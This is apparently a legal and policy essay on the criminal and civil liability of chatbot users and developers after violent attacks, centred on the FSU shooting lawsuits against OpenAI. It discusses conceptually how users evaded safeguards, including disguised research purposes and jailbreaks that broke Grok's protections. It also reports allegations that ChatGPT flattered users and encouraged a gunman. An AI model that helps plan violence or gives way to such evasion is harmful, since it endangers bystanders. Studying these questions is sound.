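Checking credentials doesn't reveal what someone intends, either. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator told the Times that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-assisted Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already online. If the accusation is true, someone preparing an attack might have passed a check of professional qualifications. Developers should therefore keep monitoring vetted accounts and give each user only the access their work requires.

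### Researchers who hid their purpose

Anthropic found that some of the users it banned in 2026 had scientific training. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in areas such as cyberattacks, fraud and biology. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report contains five biological cases, all involving researchers who used Claude for advanced work with both legitimate and harmful applications. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

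McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that, according to Anthropic, these users got around its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. This justifies a ban, but it is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it may seem. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it even for harmless work. Someone who expects the classifiers to block a legitimate question also has a reason to disguise it. Anthropic itself claims only that the research could have supported the development of weapons.

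Only one of the misuse cases in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may be part of the reason. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only in June, so people had less than three months to misuse them in the period the report covers.

The five cases can't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic writes in the report that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified, according to an Associated Press story on WDBO. Anthropic also could not include anyone it had failed to detect.

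Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, whereas OpenAI reportedly told no authorities about the users in the Journal's report. That difference matters most for users with scientific training, because a ban alone does little to stop them. A beginner who loses access to a chatbot may have no other way to continue, but a trained researcher still has their skills, possibly a laboratory, and whatever the model had already told them.

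## The user's criminal responsibility: Las Vegas and Pirkkala

A company can ban a user on suspicion, but a criminal court needs proof of what the user did and intended. After two attacks in 2025, police looked for some of that proof in the attackers' conversations with chatbots.

### Two attacks and what investigators found

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. According to the Associated Press's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), he shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and the sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer" (MPR News, 2025).

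According to Scripps News' *Investigators*, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Neither the police nor OpenAI described a jailbreak. If OpenAI's account is right, Livelsberger got his answers just by asking, and the warnings did not deter him.

Livelsberger's death ruled out a trial. The police concluded, partly from the chat history, searches and notes on his phone, that he had acted alone, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*. Such records can help to clear other people, but these left his intent unclear. He wrote that he meant to kill only himself, but a federal explosives investigator pointed to physical evidence that he may have wanted to hurt others.

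In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school on 20 May 2025. Their wounds were superficial, according to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset. Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder* reports that police found hundreds of searches he had made with AI before the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) records that a manifesto attributed to him mentioned ChatGPT by name. According to an analysis cited by Security Management, he spent months refining the manifesto and his plan with a chatbot.

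None of these reports mentions a jailbreak either. But his months of use gave the company time to review his account, so better monitoring might have helped here even if better refusals would not have.

The boy admitted three counts of attempted manslaughter. The Pirkanmaa District Court instead convicted him of three attempted murders, finding that he had decided on the attack in advance and wanted both to kill his victims and to become famous. Under Finnish law, manslaughter is also an intentional killing, and premeditation can make it murder. The court imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible. He went into involuntary psychiatric treatment, and the court ordered him to pay his victims about €39,600.

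### Why the chatbot does not reduce the attacker's guilt

The Finnish case depended on what the boy did, what he intended and whether he could understand what he was doing. An attacker commits the same crime whether the information came from a chatbot or a library book.

An attacker would gain nothing by arguing that the chatbot had encouraged him. If a friend urges someone to commit murder, the friend may be guilty too, but the murderer is no less guilty. The developer's possible responsibility is therefore a separate question, and a finding against the developer wouldn't acquit the user.

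A chatbot could affect a user's criminal responsibility indirectly, by feeding a delusion so severe that he no longer understood what he was doing. A court might then excuse him because of his illness, whether a chatbot, a book or a voice in his head had fed the delusion. A judge might also consider a chatbot's influence when sentencing a user.

A jailbreak would, if anything, make the attacker's legal position worse, because someone who spends hours getting past refusals can hardly claim not to have known that the information was dangerous. The jailbreak is weaker evidence that he planned to use the information, since many people jailbreak models out of curiosity.

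### Chat logs as evidence

Legal experts interviewed for Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (2026) say courts treat chatbot conversations much like internet searches. Users often ask chatbots very direct questions because they believe nobody else will read them. According to DW, one expert told the UK parliament that such logs increasingly appear in court filings. Florida prosecutors have gathered the ChatGPT messages of the man awaiting trial for the Florida State University shooting, according to The Irish Times' *Florida opens criminal inquiry over ChatGPT role in fatal university shooting* (2026).

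The timing of a question affects what it can prove. A question about weapons may show preparation if the person asked it a week before an attack, but not if they asked it a day afterwards, when it may instead show that they knew something the public did not.

The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht suggests how much chat logs can add to a criminal case. In November 2026, a federal jury convicted him of starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people near Los Angeles in January 2025. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of planning a mass killing, but they had to prove that he lit the fire maliciously, and they used his ChatGPT conversations to do so.

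At his first trial, in June, they presented digital records as evidence of his state of mind. Investigators had gone through thousands of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he used several times a week as a kind of diary, according to América TeVé's *Declaran juicio nulo tras punto muerto del jurado en caso de incendio*. In one, he asked why he was angry all the time. The jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal.

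According to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*, prosecutors dropped one charge for the retrial and relied more on location data and fire experts, and less on his anger. They still used a question he had asked ChatGPT at the scene, about whether someone is responsible for a fire started by a cigarette, and argued that he was building an alibi. The question could also be innocent, since someone who feared he had caused a fire by accident might ask it. His phone's location, about nine metres from the flames, made the prosecutors' reading easier to believe.

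Too much changed between the trials to tell what the logs contributed to the verdict. One juror who favoured acquittal in June doubted that the fire could have smouldered underground for six days, and no chat log could have resolved that doubt. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, told Levenson that the logs "are neither a confession nor a crime scene".

Haney is right if the logs are the only evidence. Suppose half of all guilty people ask a certain question and only 1% of innocent people do. Asking it then multiplies the odds of guilt by 50. If other evidence makes guilt as likely as innocence, the probability of guilt rises from 50% to about 98%. If the only other fact is that the person is one of a million residents, it rises from one in a million to about one in 20,000.

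Even the factor of 50 is too high when investigators can search a long history for something damning. If one innocent conversation in 1,000 looks sinister out of context, someone with 3,000 innocent conversations has about a 95% chance of having at least one that does. A jury should therefore hear how many conversations the investigators read, as well as the ones they picked.

No legal privilege protects conversations with chatbots as it does those with a doctor or lawyer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls this a "huge issue" and fears government surveillance. Nils Gilman, a historian at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, wants a legal privilege for AI. Such a privilege need not shield people who plan attacks, because the privilege for lawyers already excludes clients who seek help with a future crime. A chatbot privilege with a similar exception could protect Rinderknecht's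 diary entries while leaving a request for help with an attack available to prosecutors.

### When asking becomes a crime

A user who has asked for help but hasn't attacked anyone is a harder case. In the United States, an attempt generally requires the intent to commit a crime and a "substantial step" towards it that strongly confirms that intent. Scouting the target or buying materials can qualify. A question to a chatbot would usually count only as preparation, although a court might see months of detailed planning against a named target differently. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which, like the American rule, leaves people time to change their minds.

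A British case shows how someone who discusses mass shootings can become criminally liable by trying to buy a weapon. Rex Clark and Sofija Vinogradova exchanged messages about mass shootings and paid an online supplier for a pistol that never arrived. She admitted attempting to obtain a firearm, and a jury convicted him of it. The Metropolitan Police's *Young couple jailed for attempting to buy firearm and discussing mass shootings* (2026) reports that both received prison sentences of six years or more. The payment was the attempt, and the messages helped to explain what they might have done with the gun.

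AI agents could bring users to this line sooner. If a user tells an agent to buy bomb materials and it does, a court would probably treat the purchase as the user's own act.

Conspiracy is an agreement between people to commit a crime, so a user almost certainly can't conspire with a program. US federal courts don't even count an agreement with an undercover officer, because the officer doesn't intend to carry it out. Some states convict a person who only believes he has a partner, but those laws were written on the assumption that the partner is human. Two users can conspire with each other to carry out an attack, and a shared chat log could be strong evidence of what they agreed.

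The law on threats fits just as badly. A threat normally has to reach, or be meant to reach, another person. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court also required proof that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening. Someone who thinks he is confiding in a machine probably hasn't consciously disregarded that risk. The case would be different if he knew that staff review conversations and wrote to frighten them.

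US law counts most bombs as weapons of mass destruction. It punishes making, acquiring or using such weapons, and attempting, threatening or conspiring to do so, but it doesn't forbid asking how they work. It is a separate offence to teach another person to make them, either intending that the knowledge be used for a violent crime or knowing that the other person plans one. A user could commit that offence by passing a chatbot's answer to a would-be attacker, but not merely by asking the chatbot.

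### Britain's offence of possessing information

Britain imposes criminal liability much earlier. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, without a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned anything.

Morgan McKenzie, a Welsh teenager, had discussed attacking a concert. In the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen sentenced after guilty plea for possessing terrorist material*, prosecutors say he was fantasising and seeking attention, and had no credible plot or terrorist purpose. He still received 14 months' custody for the manuals he possessed. By contrast, Alfie Coleman bought from undercover officers what he thought was a working pistol, and a jury convicted him of preparing terrorist acts, according to Reuters' *British white supremacist found guilty of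 plotting gun attack*. UKNIP's *Essex man jailed for 13 years after plotting extreme right-wing terrorist attack* reports that he was sentenced to 13 and a half years.

These cases concerned manuals and other documents, but section 58 would probably also apply to a saved chatbot answer, because it is an electronic record. The offence covers information that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as bomb instructions. It doesn't cover a building's opening hours, even if a terrorist would find them useful.

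Oddly, the user's guilt may therefore depend on the model's safeguards. If two people send the same request and only one gets an answer, only that person possesses the information. Prosecutors might charge the other with attempting to collect it, but would have to prove what he meant to obtain.

Drawing the line early lets police intervene before anyone buys a weapon, but it can also punish people who need help. In August 2025, a 17-year-old from Merseyside rang the police to say he was thinking of carrying out an attack. Prosecutors accepted that he may partly have wanted help with his mental health. He pleaded guilty to four section 58 offences (Crown Prosecution Service, *Teenager who downloaded terrorist material is sentenced*, 2026). The court gave him a three-year rehabilitation order rather than custody, which seems right. Fewer young people will make such calls if they expect to be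 convicted.

### A novelist, a researcher and a planner

Suppose three people in Britain each use the same words to ask a chatbot how to make a bomb, and save the answer. One is writing a thriller, one is testing the safeguards without the company's permission, and one wants to kill people.

The novelist needs a reasonable excuse. Section 58 expressly lists journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses but doesn't mention fiction, so she would have to rely on the general defence. Once she produces some evidence for it, such as a draft chapter, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. They might argue that a thriller doesn't need working instructions.

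The researcher is safer if he belongs to a university. An independent tester can't be sure a court would call his work academic, though he could also use the general defence. A test plan dated before the request would help him far more than an explanation after his arrest.

The planner has no excuse. If he also has a political, religious, racial or other ideological cause, he may be guilty of preparing terrorist acts, because that offence covers any conduct in preparation for an attack. The request itself could be enough if prosecutors can prove his intent from other evidence.

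In the United States, none of the three would normally have committed a crime yet. The planner would commit one when he took a substantial step toward an attack. Before then, police might have little to charge him with, even if the company had reported him.

### Company rules and good-faith testers

A company's usage policy is part of its contract with the user, and the company can enforce it by banning the user without proving anything in court. This lower standard is reasonable because losing access to a chatbot is much less serious than going to prison. But a company that acts on suspicion will sometimes ban people with legitimate reasons for asking, such as novelists, so they should be able to appeal to a person who can consider those reasons.

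Breaking the policy isn't a crime in itself. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break one of the Act's main provisions merely by misusing access they are entitled to. By that reasoning, a jailbreak through an ordinary account is probably not hacking, because the user only sends text to a service that is open to him. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban has a weaker defence. Courts have not settled either question for chatbots.

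Participants in Anthropic's bounty had the company's permission, but many useful tests are done without it. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that US government investigators posed as ordinary users when they got four leading chatbots to help with hypothetical attacks. If the investigators had identified themselves, the companies could have treated their accounts differently, and the results would have been weaker evidence of how the chatbots respond to the public.

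A private researcher who does the same thing lacks the government's standing. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The department wrote the policy with software flaws in mind, and it is unclear whether a model discussing bombs counts as one. The policy also doesn't stop a company from banning or suing the researcher.

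Developers could close part of this gap by promising not to sue or permanently ban testers who follow set rules. The rules should require testers to stop once they have shown the weakness, keep dangerous answers secure and report the flaw privately. The promise shouldn't cover anyone who publishes working instructions or tries them out.

Such a promise would tempt people planning attacks to call themselves testers. An independent body could therefore register test plans in advance and keep them secret from the company until the test was over. If the company banned a tester or reported one to the police, the body could confirm that the tester had registered the plan before sending the first message. Someone planning an attack could register too, so the police should treat registration as evidence of good faith but still check what else the person had been doing.

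## The Florida State University shooting: can the developer be liable?

Even if an attacker is convicted, a victim's family can sue a company whose carelessness or defective product contributed to the death. Families and survivors of a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) are trying to hold OpenAI responsible in this way.

### The shooting and the lawsuits

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at FSU's student union in Tallahassee. Five other people survived gunshot wounds. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and are seeking the death penalty. His trial is due to start in June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

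Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued several OpenAI companies and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months and that it answered practical questions up to the day of the attack. He also told it he was lonely and discussed extremist politics, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people. She says ChatGPT never flagged them for a person to review.

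Ikner needed no jailbreak to get the alleged answers. Joshi says he used ChatGPT "in the manner in which it was intended, but in a malicious manner". She lists jailbreak detection among the safeguards OpenAI could have used, but it would have had nothing to detect if he simply asked. Other safeguards she lists fit her account better, including software that classifies a user's intent, memory that tracks warning signs, and more automatic referral to human reviewers.

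Other victims have sued too. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes a federal suit by a survivor, Reese Gourley. Two more plaintiffs, in *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in a Reuters story carried by CNA that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". He also said that after the shooting, OpenAI found an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to the police.

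In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence, and Joshi has told the court that the company can't rely on it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

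Some plaintiffs then amended their complaints. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too. The court does not appear to have ruled by then. When the judge rules, he or she will assume the alleged facts are true and decide only whether the law would allow a claim based on them. If Joshi wins at that stage, she will still have to prove her allegations.

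### Design defect

The case is in federal court because Joshi and the defendants come from different states, but Florida law governs her claims. To win her design-defect claim, she must prove that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was unreasonably dangerous, and that this caused her husband's death. She doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The fact that Chabba never used ChatGPT doesn't defeat the claim, because Florida has let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976).

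Joshi says ChatGPT's design fails both of the usual tests. Under the test the Florida Supreme Court preferred in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Few people would expect a chatbot to help someone prepare a mass shooting, but most would expect it to answer a question about a legally owned gun. The result therefore depends on whether the jury looks at each answer separately or at the whole conversation.

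The other test weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and usually compares the design with a safer alternative. Claude's results in CCDH's tests are good evidence that a commercial chatbot can respond to troubling context.

However, CCDH ran those tests at least six months after the shooting, and Florida law requires juries to consider what was technically possible when the company made the product. Joshi therefore needs evidence of what was possible in April 2025. Anthropic had published its first classifiers by then, but they covered only CBRN weapons. They don't show that anyone could reliably recognise a future gunman from months of mostly ordinary conversation.

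Joshi also alleges that staff warned OpenAI in 2024 that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered and manipulated people, and that the company released it anyway. This allegation could help her case if the gunman used the model and its flattery encouraged him. She can't blame the unusually flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, because it came out about a week after the shooting.

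### Failure to warn

For this claim, Joshi must prove that OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger that wasn't obvious, that it didn't adequately warn of that danger, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the death.

The last step is the hardest because a notice that ChatGPT might help people plan violence would hardly deter someone who wanted that help. OpenAI says ChatGPT warned Matthew Livelsberger, but he still blew up the vehicle in Las Vegas. A warning could not have helped Chabba either, because he was visiting the campus for work and had no way to protect himself from a stranger's use of a chatbot.

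Joshi argues that warnings would have helped bystanders, the police and OpenAI to notice dangerous behaviour earlier. This seems the weakest of her main claims. A parent who had read a warning might look more closely at a child's conversations, but Joshi would have to show that someone close to the gunman would probably have done so. Some of the dangers she lists, such as content that targets particular individuals, also have little to do with an attack on strangers.

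Warnings can also protect a company. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's output, partly because OpenAI had warned users that the chatbot's answers could be wrong.

When OpenAI says it had no duty to warn, it may also mean that it had no duty to alert the police to a dangerous user. Whether such a duty exists matters more when staff already know about the user, as in the lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

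### Negligence

Negligence requires a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), people in Florida generally have a duty when their conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. But courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for a stranger's crimes, and usually look for some control by the defendant over the criminal or what he used.

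Joshi argues that OpenAI had control because it could restrict or close any account. That is true, and it distinguishes OpenAI from a book publisher, who can't take back a copy from a dangerous reader. But it doesn't show that OpenAI had reason to close this particular account.

OpenAI says it could not have known about the plan. Perhaps no employee read the conversations before the shooting, but negligence law also considers what a reasonably careful company would have discovered. OpenAI's computers processed every message, and a jury would have to decide whether reasonable monitoring would have picked out this user from hundreds of millions without too many false alarms. He would be much easier to pick out from months of worrying conversation than from one innocent-looking question.

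Joshi's claim of negligent entrustment raises the same problem. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable after its clerk sold a gun to a visibly drunk customer who then shot someone. ChatGPT had no clerk to see the user, and an account is much less obviously dangerous than a gun. The comparison works only if the court finds that OpenAI should have noticed warning signs in the messages.

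Joshi also claims gross negligence and seeks punitive damages. To win those damages, she needs strong evidence that the company consciously disregarded a serious danger, and showing that it failed to build the best possible monitor would not be enough.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

If the court accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product, the strict liability claims would fail but the ordinary negligence claim would remain. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually refused to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the guide was not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like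 a compass.

ChatGPT has features of both. It supplies information, as the guide did, but it is also software that a company designs, tests and changes, and that responds differently to each user.

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida allowed the product liability claims to continue so far as they concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind the judge in Joshi's case.

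If that judge follows Conway, Joshi's strongest product claims will be about what ChatGPT failed to do, such as connect warning signs or refer a conversation to a person. Her complaint about the factual answers looks more like the claim that failed in the mushroom case. But the two kinds of claim are hard to separate completely, because no one can tell that ChatGPT missed the warning signs without reading what it and the user wrote.

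### Section 230 and text that the model wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a bomb recipe on a forum, the law usually protects the forum. The law doesn't protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

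Joshi expects OpenAI to use this defence and gives two reasons why it should fail. The first is that ChatGPT analyses questions and answers them itself, so it is more than a passive store of other people's words. This is a good argument, because nobody else wrote the sentences the gunman allegedly received.

Her second reason is that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it trains ChatGPT on. This is less persuasive, because other people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. It also lets OpenAI argue that a model only rearranges other people's information. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court protected Google from liability when its automatic search extracts joined two unrelated pieces of text and made a man look like a child abuser.

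But Google's extracts copied existing text, whereas ChatGPT composes new sentences, so *O'Kroley* probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's output. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a service also loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes content unlawful. Two of the politicians behind Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. Their view doesn't bind a court, and higher courts haven't yet settled the question. The *Garcia* decision was not based on Section 230.

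If Section 230 covered generated text, the developer's safeguards would matter much less in court, because even a company that had carelessly released a chatbot without any could argue that someone else had provided the harmful information.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects a great deal of dangerous information. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A civil judgment can also violate the First Amendment, because the fear of large damages may stop people from publishing.

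*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows that this protection can have limits. A contract killer had followed a murder manual, and the victims' families sued its publisher. The appeals court let the case go ahead, but the publisher had accepted, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. Joshi doesn't allege that OpenAI wanted anyone to commit murder, so *Rice* helps her only a little.

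OpenAI also has to show that ChatGPT's output is speech in the constitutional sense. Because a program has no opinions to express, OpenAI could argue that the output reflects the company's choices in training the model, or that users have a right to receive information. Conway considered similar arguments in *Garcia* and said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

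The users' right is probably the better argument. If courts gave chatbot answers no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise the governor. But courts can protect those answers without protecting every decision about how a company runs its service. Requiring OpenAI to review an account after repeated signs of violence would restrict much less speech than making it pay damages whenever a criminal used a true fact it had provided.

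The speech defence also partly conflicts with Section 230. To use Section 230, OpenAI has to say that someone else provided the information, but part of the speech defence requires it to say that the answers are its own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230. OpenAI can still argue the two defences as alternatives, and its users' right to receive information doesn't depend on who the speaker is.

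### Whether the crime breaks the chain

Joshi must first prove that her husband would probably have lived if OpenAI had acted properly. OpenAI's argument that the facts were in public sources is strongest here, because a refusal might have changed little. Joshi alleges that some of ChatGPT's last answers concerned a gun that then failed to fire, so those answers are unlikely to have caused the death. But she also alleges that ChatGPT had given the shooter information about the gun he used.

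The fact that the information was available elsewhere doesn't answer her claim that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and acted. The gunman could have found the same information with a search engine, but that would not have offset a reviewer's call to the police. Its availability also doesn't answer her allegation that ChatGPT encouraged his fixation, because reading a fact in a manual is different from hearing it from what feels like a friend. OpenAI denies any encouragement, and a court can check that denial against the full logs.

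The claim about noticing has a different weakness, because it depends on several things going right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, there was a 60% chance that a reviewer would have seen the conversations in time, a 50% chance that the reviewer would then have called the police, and a 50% chance that the police would then have prevented the attack. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. Florida requires proof that the harm was more likely than not avoidable, and in *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984) its Supreme Court refused to award damages for the loss of a smaller chance. If the three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 79% for the combined chance to reach 50%. Joshi therefore needs evidence about every step.

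Even if OpenAI's failure contributed to the death, the company can argue that the gunman's decision to kill was the real cause. Under Florida law, a later crime doesn't rule out liability for earlier carelessness if the crime was a foreseeable result of it. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1977), someone stole a rental car that Avis had allegedly left unlocked, with its key in the ignition, and injured another driver. The Florida Supreme Court allowed that driver to sue Avis.

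OpenAI could hardly argue that violent misuse in general was unforeseeable. Its policies prohibit such misuse, and police had announced in January 2025 that Livelsberger used ChatGPT to plan his explosion. But if knowing that some users are violent were enough for liability, the company would be responsible for nearly every crime in which ChatGPT played a part. Joshi has a much better case if the conversations showed that this particular user was dangerous.

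*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) supports OpenAI on this point. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their services and failing to remove them. The case was about aiding terrorism under a federal statute, so it doesn't decide a negligence claim under Florida law. ChatGPT also allegedly wrote answers that the user then used, which goes beyond hosting his messages. Still, the justices' unwillingness to treat the provider of a general service as an accomplice could influence other courts.

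### How a jury could divide the fault

In a hypothetical case, a jury sets damages at $10 million and finds the gunman 80% at fault, the chatbot's developer 15%, and a gun owner who left his weapon unlocked 5%. The amount the developer pays depends on the rule the court applies.

| Rule | Gunman | Developer | Gun owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for their own share | $8 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
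| The court leaves the gunman out when it divides the damages between the careless parties | Liable for the full loss | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |

A gunman in prison can rarely pay $8 million, so under the first rule the family might collect only $2 million. Under the second rule, the developer and gun owner cover the whole loss, split 15 to 5. The family could still pursue the gunman, but it couldn't collect the same damages twice.

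Florida usually makes each careless party pay only its own share of the damages. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which concerned a shooting in a shop's car park, the Florida Supreme Court refused to let the defendants reduce what they owed by assigning fault to the gunman, because protecting the victim from such a crime was exactly what they had failed to do. In 2023, Florida changed this rule for property owners and operators, and juries in cases against them must now consider the criminal's fault as well. That change doesn't mention software companies, so the older rule may still apply to OpenAI.

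If it does, even a small share of the blame could be very expensive. If OpenAI were the only careless party, it could owe all the damages, although almost everyone would think the gunman far more to blame. That may make judges more cautious about finding that OpenAI had a duty. Dividing the damages according to each party's fault seems fairer to the developer, but it leaves the victim's family to bear the share the gunman can't pay.

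### If the user had defeated a safeguard

A developer in a jailbreak case could argue that the user misused the product in a way the developer had tried to prevent. Manufacturers have won with similar arguments. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the employer had substantially altered the machine, even though the manufacturer knew that customers did this.

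A jailbreak on a hosted model is different because the user alters nothing. He types text into a service meant to take text from anyone, and the model's response results from how the developer built it. The machine case is much closer to retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Its developer could say that a stranger changed the model after release, although a court might still ask whether the release was careless when such changes were so easy to foresee.

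Florida courts generally ask whether a misuse was foreseeable. Jailbreaks plainly are, since developers discuss them in their safety documents and pay people to find them. So the existence of a jailbreak shouldn't automatically excuse a developer. If it did, developers would have an incentive to add only a flimsy refusal, because making a model refuse once before answering would protect them from a lawsuit they could otherwise face.

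But not every successful jailbreak proves a defect. Outside testers keep finding jailbreaks even in the best-protected models, and holding developers liable for every one would push them to refuse many more legitimate questions. A court should compare the developer's safeguards with what was reasonably possible at the time.

FAR.AI's results suggest what this evidence could look like. The same set of jailbreak techniques easily broke Grok 4.5's safeguards but failed against two competitors. If someone used one of those techniques on Grok to prepare an attack, the victims could argue that the company had failed to fix a known weakness that others had fixed. If the attacker had instead needed months and a new technique that also worked on every competing model, the developer would have a strong case that its design was reasonable.

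What the developer knew also matters. Once a researcher has reported a working jailbreak, the developer can no longer say it didn't know about the weakness. It should then have a reasonable time to fix the problem, but less time if the jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon than if it produces insults.

A jailbreak can also change how fault is divided. Suppose the gunman in the invented case had spent weeks on a jailbreak, and the jury raised his share to 90% and lowered the developer's to 5%. If each party paid only its own share, the developer would owe $500,000 instead of $1.5 million. If the court left the gunman out of the division, the developer and gun owner would be equally at fault and would owe $5 million each. If the developer were the only careless party, it would owe the full $10 million with or without the jailbreak, unless its safeguards were good enough to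 avoid liability altogether.

A jailbreak would have strengthened Joshi's case in one respect, because a user who tries to get past refusals gives the developer's monitors a reason to look at the account. The questions in her complaint were harder to catch because many would have been harmless from almost anyone else. A jury could more easily decide that the developer should have blocked a request for nerve agent instructions, even if the user had tried to disguise it.

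### Florida's own lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on 1 June 2026. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he cited the FSU shooting among several acts of violence. PPC Land lists ten claims. Five concern unfair or deceptive business practices, including one about children's privacy. The other five are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation.

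The state has an advantage over Joshi on some of these claims. It can show that OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT's safety without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, though a few terrible cases may not be enough to show that the company's statements were misleading. The state will still need to link the product to actual harm for its negligence and design claims.

The state seeks damages and an end to the practices it calls dangerous, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In its complaint, the state says Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. That matters because a chief executive isn't liable for his company's wrongs just because he runs it, but he can be liable for wrongs he took part in.

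OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls and tools for detecting a user's age, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues*. These measures address the state's claims about children better than its claims about the shooting, since parental controls would not normally apply to an adult student.

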